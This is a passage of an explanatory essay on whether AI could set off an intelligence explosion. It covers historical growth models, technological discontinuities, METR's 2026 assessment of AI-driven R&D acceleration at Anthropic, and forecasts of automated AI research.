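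Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on long-run population estimates. Rising seas separated several regions at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This is what one would expect if more people produce more ideas. But the comparison covers only a few regions, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

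The long-run data are much weaker than they look in the table. Published estimates of world population range from about 170 million to 400 million for the year 1, and from about 250 million to 345 million for the year 1000. Depending on which we choose, the population may have doubled over that millennium or fallen by more than a third. Estimates of output are even less reliable, because for most of that period economists have to infer income from sparse evidence or assume that it was near subsistence.

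*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long review of premodern growth, examines whether economic growth is likely to stay steady, increase radically or fall back towards zero. A commenter on the review who had built a statistical model of long-run growth called the data so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate. The commenter added that a curve that fits isn't enough, because any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, fits if the model places no restrictions on the gaps between the curve and the data.

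The data can't easily distinguish Kremer's smooth acceleration from Hanson's steps, or from a single acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. On Kremer's account, replacing human researchers with AGI would restore a process that ran for thousands of years. If the Industrial Revolution was a unique event, there may be no such process to restore, and the case for an explosion would rest mainly on what we know about AI research, such as estimates of the returns to research.

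### How rare are sudden jumps?

Hanson and Kremer describe growth over many generations. AI Impacts instead looked for single advances that moved a technology far ahead of its previous trend. It measures each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are an example of this. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to 35 in 1986, about 0.4 degrees a year. In 1987 researchers found one that worked at 93 degrees, a gain that would have taken about 140 years at the old rate.

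In 2020, AI Impacts reported on its expanded study of 37 technological trends, which found ten events that clearly produced more than a century's progress at once. Besides the superconductor, they included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Ten is a lot for 37 trends, but AI Impacts partly looked where people had suggested there might be a jump, so jumps must be much rarer across all measurable trends in technology.

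AI Impacts is not convinced that AGI is more likely than other technologies to bring a large jump, though it regards the question as open. It rejects the argument that a jump would follow because a company could copy the first AGI and have a huge number of them almost at once. Most software is easy to copy, but a new audio player doesn't transform the world, because it is only slightly better than the one it replaces. Copying the first AGI would have a sudden effect only if that AGI were already much better than the AI people were using before.

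Another argument is that general intelligence depends on one simple trick, so finding it would bring most of the gains at once. AI Impacts replies that people have made many simple discoveries before without causing large jumps in progress. It would take the argument more seriously if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause such jumps.

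This evidence doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because progress can keep accelerating without a jump. AI Impacts recognises this but is still doubtful, because feedback loops are common and very few become fast and lasting enough to dominate the world.

Yudkowsky's example of a loop that did take off is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. At a k of 0.9994, one split leads to a chain of about 1,700 on average before the chain dies out. At a k of 1.0006, which Fermi's reactor reached, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi's team raised k from the first value to the second by sliding a control rod out a little at a time.

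At that setting, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. With k only slightly above 1, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of splitting, so each round took about a tenth of a second. If each round had taken a month, the same reactor would have needed 96 years to double. The reaction grows if k is above 1, but its speed also depends on the length of each round, just as the speed of AI progress depends on generation time.

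As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the reactor also differs from AI research because every uranium atom splits in much the same way, whereas an AI can't apply the same software improvement twice. Fermi could calculate in advance when his reactor would pass the threshold, but nobody can yet do that for AI.

### Tools that make better tools

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that the loop people expect from AGI, in which machines help build better machines, is much less new than it sounds, because people have always used their best tools to make better ones. Computers already do calculations for engineers that no person could do, and this has led to continued growth without an explosion.

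He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses powerful computers to design its chips, and better chips make those computers more powerful. But Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's. Naam concludes that feedback that speeds up a process usually meets other feedback that slows it down.

A company's growth can slow for reasons that have little to do with its technology, such as running out of customers. Moore's Law is a better measure of Intel's loop, but its doubling time didn't keep shrinking either, so Naam is right that the loop didn't explode.

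Hanson had made a related argument with the story of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, and also showed video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how useful such tools would be. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

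Hanson counted at most three times in human history when tools improving one another changed the growth rate of the world economy. If people have tried thousands of such feedback loops, the base rate for an explosion is very low.

The usual reply is that people were the slow part of each of these loops. A mouse helped Engelbart's engineers work, but it didn't make them smarter. If engineers need 12 months of thinking for each generation of chips, faster computers can't shorten a generation to less than 12 months. If computers can also do the thinking, generation times can keep halving, as they did in Solomonoff's example.

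This reply greatly weakens the evidence from Intel and Engelbart. Someone who expects an explosion after AGI would have predicted that these loops wouldn't explode, because people still had to do the thinking. A past loop's failure to explode is evidence against that view only if people who hold it should have expected the loop to explode.

Vinding, however, gives good reasons to doubt that human software engineers are by far the main obstacle to better machines. With a million times as many agents writing software, he expects hardware production and energy to become the next bottlenecks. Improving those means improving much of the economy, so he thinks asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He also estimates that most engines and power sources already reach 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum possible efficiency, which leaves room for fewer than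 three doublings. The software for training AI may have far more room to improve, so this limit applies more to what AI could do in the physical world than to how fast AI itself improves.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, distinguished weak from strong recursion in autumn 2026, which helps separate earlier technological feedback loops from the new one in AI. In weak recursion, a technology is important for making more and better versions of itself. Iron tools helped smiths make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even people don't do it, since they pass on more knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

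Ball sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion at AI companies and almost none for strong recursion. He wants people to keep control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. His employer, OpenAI, would have a lot to lose from such a ban. Ball says the views are his own, and the distinction between weak and strong recursion doesn't depend on who employs him.

It is more useful for deciding who controls AI development than for predicting its speed. In weak recursion people set the direction, but engineers could spend 12 months on each generation or just a day approving a plan that AI then carries out, which need not take a year. Ball thinks weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has.

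## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and what do forecasters expect?

Ball's prediction that weak recursion will make AI improve faster is partly testable, because METR has looked for the effect inside an AI company. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026, then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

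METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also thought AI was probably responsible for most of this acceleration. This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, although outsiders can check little of it.

### What METR measured

According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained and ran its models, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

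The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall estimate of "about twice" has a wider range because it also accounts for uncertainty about what the index measures. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

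METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, but the increase doesn't show that progress sped up between the two estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models.

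METR gives reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. The index covers tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have improved less at messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the later speed-up was a return to normal. As with any claim of acceleration, the result also depends on the choice of scale.

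METR might also be underestimating it. Some of the growth rates METR saw had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

The result surprised some well-placed experts. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR therefore doesn't seem to have found what it hoped to, although their surprise doesn't make the measurement more precise.

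### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its training computing power faster than before. According to Infobae, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and AI's share has grown since then.

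If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic without AI would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

Researchers told METR they mainly use AI as an assistant. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, as METR understands it, AI can't yet do major work on the core stages of model training without human help. But the researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. In Ball's terms, METR found weak recursion and early hints of strong recursion.

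METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas for better algorithms, and found no significant obstacle. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident that it identified them all.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the cuts and describe in general terms what was missing. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

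Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He said explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

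His reason for secrecy is plausible, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and thinks Congress should demand the full report. The Indian Express reports that other critics see a contradiction in a company that warns about dangerous AI while accelerating towards it.

Anthropic also turned down a small number of METR's requests for data, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence they had, much of which had several plausible interpretations. So even the complete report would probably not settle the matter.

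### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic's figures for how much AI helps its staff are much larger than METR's figure for the company as a whole. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

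Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concluded from an eightfold increase in code that AI coding agents at least double a researcher's research output, as long as the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That condition is doubtful, because AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be. Others at METR disagree with him.

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work vary widely. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues used. In informal polls in October, employees with access to the best internal model put the gain at about 12 times, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

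Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain is very unlikely. AI would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having employees who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but spends half the day on other things gets through the day's work only 1.6 times as fast.

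In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gains may differ because people do more low-value tasks when those tasks become quick, such as making charts that nobody needs. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR doubts that the true gains are as large as reported.

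In September, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge its own contribution.

OpenAI uses a different measure. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A system that often needs help can still save a lot of time, but it is hard to tell from this measure how much faster OpenAI as a whole is progressing.

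### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
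- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

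She may be right, but the published numbers don't establish it. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes many values below 2. METR's central figures, at about 1.6, are too low if "due to AI" means that AI alone must double the pace, but they come very close if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling. Anthropic said in November that it would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

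Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises a risk report in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. METR reviewed that report alongside its main assessment and, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

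This was METR's second such criticism. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

### A tenfold gain in labour for a twofold gain in speed

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

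AI models improve because of better algorithms and because companies train them with more computing power. If each accounted for half of past progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms accounted for two-thirds of past progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

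Research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. She finds this surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff report.

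The match is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate depends heavily on the assumed importance of computing. Ho and Whitfill put computing at two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. On that assumption, progress rises with the cube root of labour, and the 4-to-9-fold range becomes 8-to-27-fold.

METR's finding is also some evidence against a very tight chip bottleneck. With a σ of 0.5, the tightest bottleneck in the earlier table, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of research. Algorithms could not then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast without more chips for experiments. The evidence isn't decisive because, although METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing as the cause, Anthropic may also have run more experiments.

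### Public models show less acceleration

The public ECI doesn't show a doubling in the rate of progress. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, only slightly above the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. If the best public score had started rising twice as fast in October 2025, it would have reached about 178 by Astra's release.

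Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who makes a similar point and adds that companies run their models with far more computing power than the public can.

The two indices also differ in that Epoch's follows the best model from any company, while METR's follows only Anthropic. Anthropic could improve faster than the frontier for a while if it was catching up. This would fit METR's suspicion that the company's earlier progress was unusually slow.

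A similar effect appears in the companies' revenue growth, which some people take as another sign of acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, total growth could speed up without either company growing faster.

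Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch found that the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A near-doubling of the pace can therefore have other causes, such as a new training method. METR argues that AI caused the latest near-doubling, but it relies mostly on evidence that the public can't see.

### A faster pace or a rising one?

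An intelligence explosion would require AI research to keep accelerating. After doubling in speed, research could instead settle at that faster pace or even slow down again.

Suppose that research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, and then a new AI tool that never improves multiplies research effort by ten. In Jones's equation, with λ and β both at 0.5, software progress immediately becomes 3.2 times as fast. Researchers then use up the easy ideas sooner, so the pace falls to about 1.7 times the old one after a year and keeps falling towards its original rate. Software eventually becomes ten times as efficient as it would have been without the tool, a permanent lead of about two years.

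The table compares this with a pace that doubles once and stays there, and with one that starts at double and doubles again every year. The middle columns show total progress in years of work at the old pace.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that never improves | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 times the old pace |
| Pace doubles once | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 times |
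| Pace keeps doubling | 2.9 | 8.7 | 20.2 | 16 times |

The differences between the cases are small after one year but very large by the third. METR's measurement covers about a year, and its interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the first two cases and nearly includes the third. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark data alone which path Anthropic is on.

A lasting doubling can come from a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that every 1 per cent improvement in software from people and chips leads, through AI's help with research, to a further improvement of s per cent. That leads to another s<sup>2</sup> per cent, if s is written as a fraction, and so on. The total is

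1 + s + s<sup>2</sup> + s<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − s)

If s is 0.5, progress settles at twice the pace it would have without the loop, and if s is 0.9, at ten times that pace. The total grows without limit only when s reaches 1. METR's finding is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

METR's central figures imply that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 60 per cent faster, which is harder to reconcile with a much weaker loop. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That puts its strength, s, between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster in the long run.

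Naam could reply with his argument that AI research faces sharply diminishing returns, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. On this view, the past year could resemble the first row of the table. AI tools improved quickly and researchers adopted them widely, which gave progress a temporary boost that will fade as the problems get harder. Anthropic's models would still be better than they would have been without the tools.

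The evidence that the pace is still rising is weaker than the evidence that it rose. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further, but could publish few details. Staff also reported twice as much help from the latest internal model as from Mythos 5, but METR gives those reports little weight. If Naam is right, Anthropic's pace should fall back over the next year or two unless its AI tools keep improving quickly. The pace should instead pass three times the old one if the loop is getting stronger.

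### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts, which has run the largest surveys on this question, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that global technological progress would then become dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median estimate was 20 per cent within two years of that point and 80 per cent within 30 years.

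Most researchers in the survey therefore seem to expect explosive progress eventually but not immediately. However, the question is about technology in general, which needs laboratories, factories and customers. AI could improve explosively for some years before the rest of the economy caught up.

The question's two-year period might also start long after the first AGI, because machines would first have to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who expected that progress would already be accelerating by then could give the question a low probability, because progress would have less room to speed up further.

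Researchers' answers have varied a lot between surveys and with the wording of the question. In 2022, the median forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The respondents know a great deal about AI, but such large differences suggest that many of them had not thought carefully about these questions.

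### Forecasts based on the research loop

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes much more specific forecasts. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers at the coding involved in AI research. This happens in early 2027, and automated research then leads to superintelligence by about the end of that year. The group presented this as a plausible path, and some of the scenario's authors expected it to take longer.

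Its record so far is mixed. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the quantities it forecast had changed at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted speed, although most of the events it described were on schedule. Based on METR's finding, Mowshowitz now thinks the acceleration of research is several months ahead of the scenario. These results are compatible because AI can fall behind a forecast on benchmarks and still help researchers more than the forecast assumed.

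Cotra thinks METR's report points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI Futures team, had projected. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks such an extrapolation gives less than a year until AI can improve itself fully. Both forecasts depend on the pace continuing to rise as in the last row of the table, and neither writer claims the extrapolation has to be right.

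Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, instead extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads. He projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share rose in a straight line from 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, it would pass 50 per cent in February 2027 and reach 100 per cent a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points would reach about 92 per cent by February 2027. Either curve could flatten if the last tasks are the hardest to automate, as METR's account of what AI can't yet do suggests they are. Even a share of 100 per cent would mean only that Claude leads the work, and the supply of chips could still limit progress.

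OpenAI has a somewhat later target of March 2028 for having an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. A company's target is weak evidence about what will happen, because ambitious targets help attract investors and staff. But OpenAI can see unreleased models that outside forecasters can't.

Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, without a sudden explosion any time soon. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 seems to have been another underestimate, if METR is right. But the AI Futures Project overestimated how fast its numbers would move in 2025, so forecasters can't correct for past errors just by making every date earlier.

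The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is undecided about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and isn't sure the debate matters much in practice. He expects AI to be far better than people in most or all respects soon, and to look "godlike" by 2040 whether or not there is an explosion. His forecast requires only that AI systems keep improving steadily, but the speed of improvement still determines how long governments and companies have to test each system before the next arrives.
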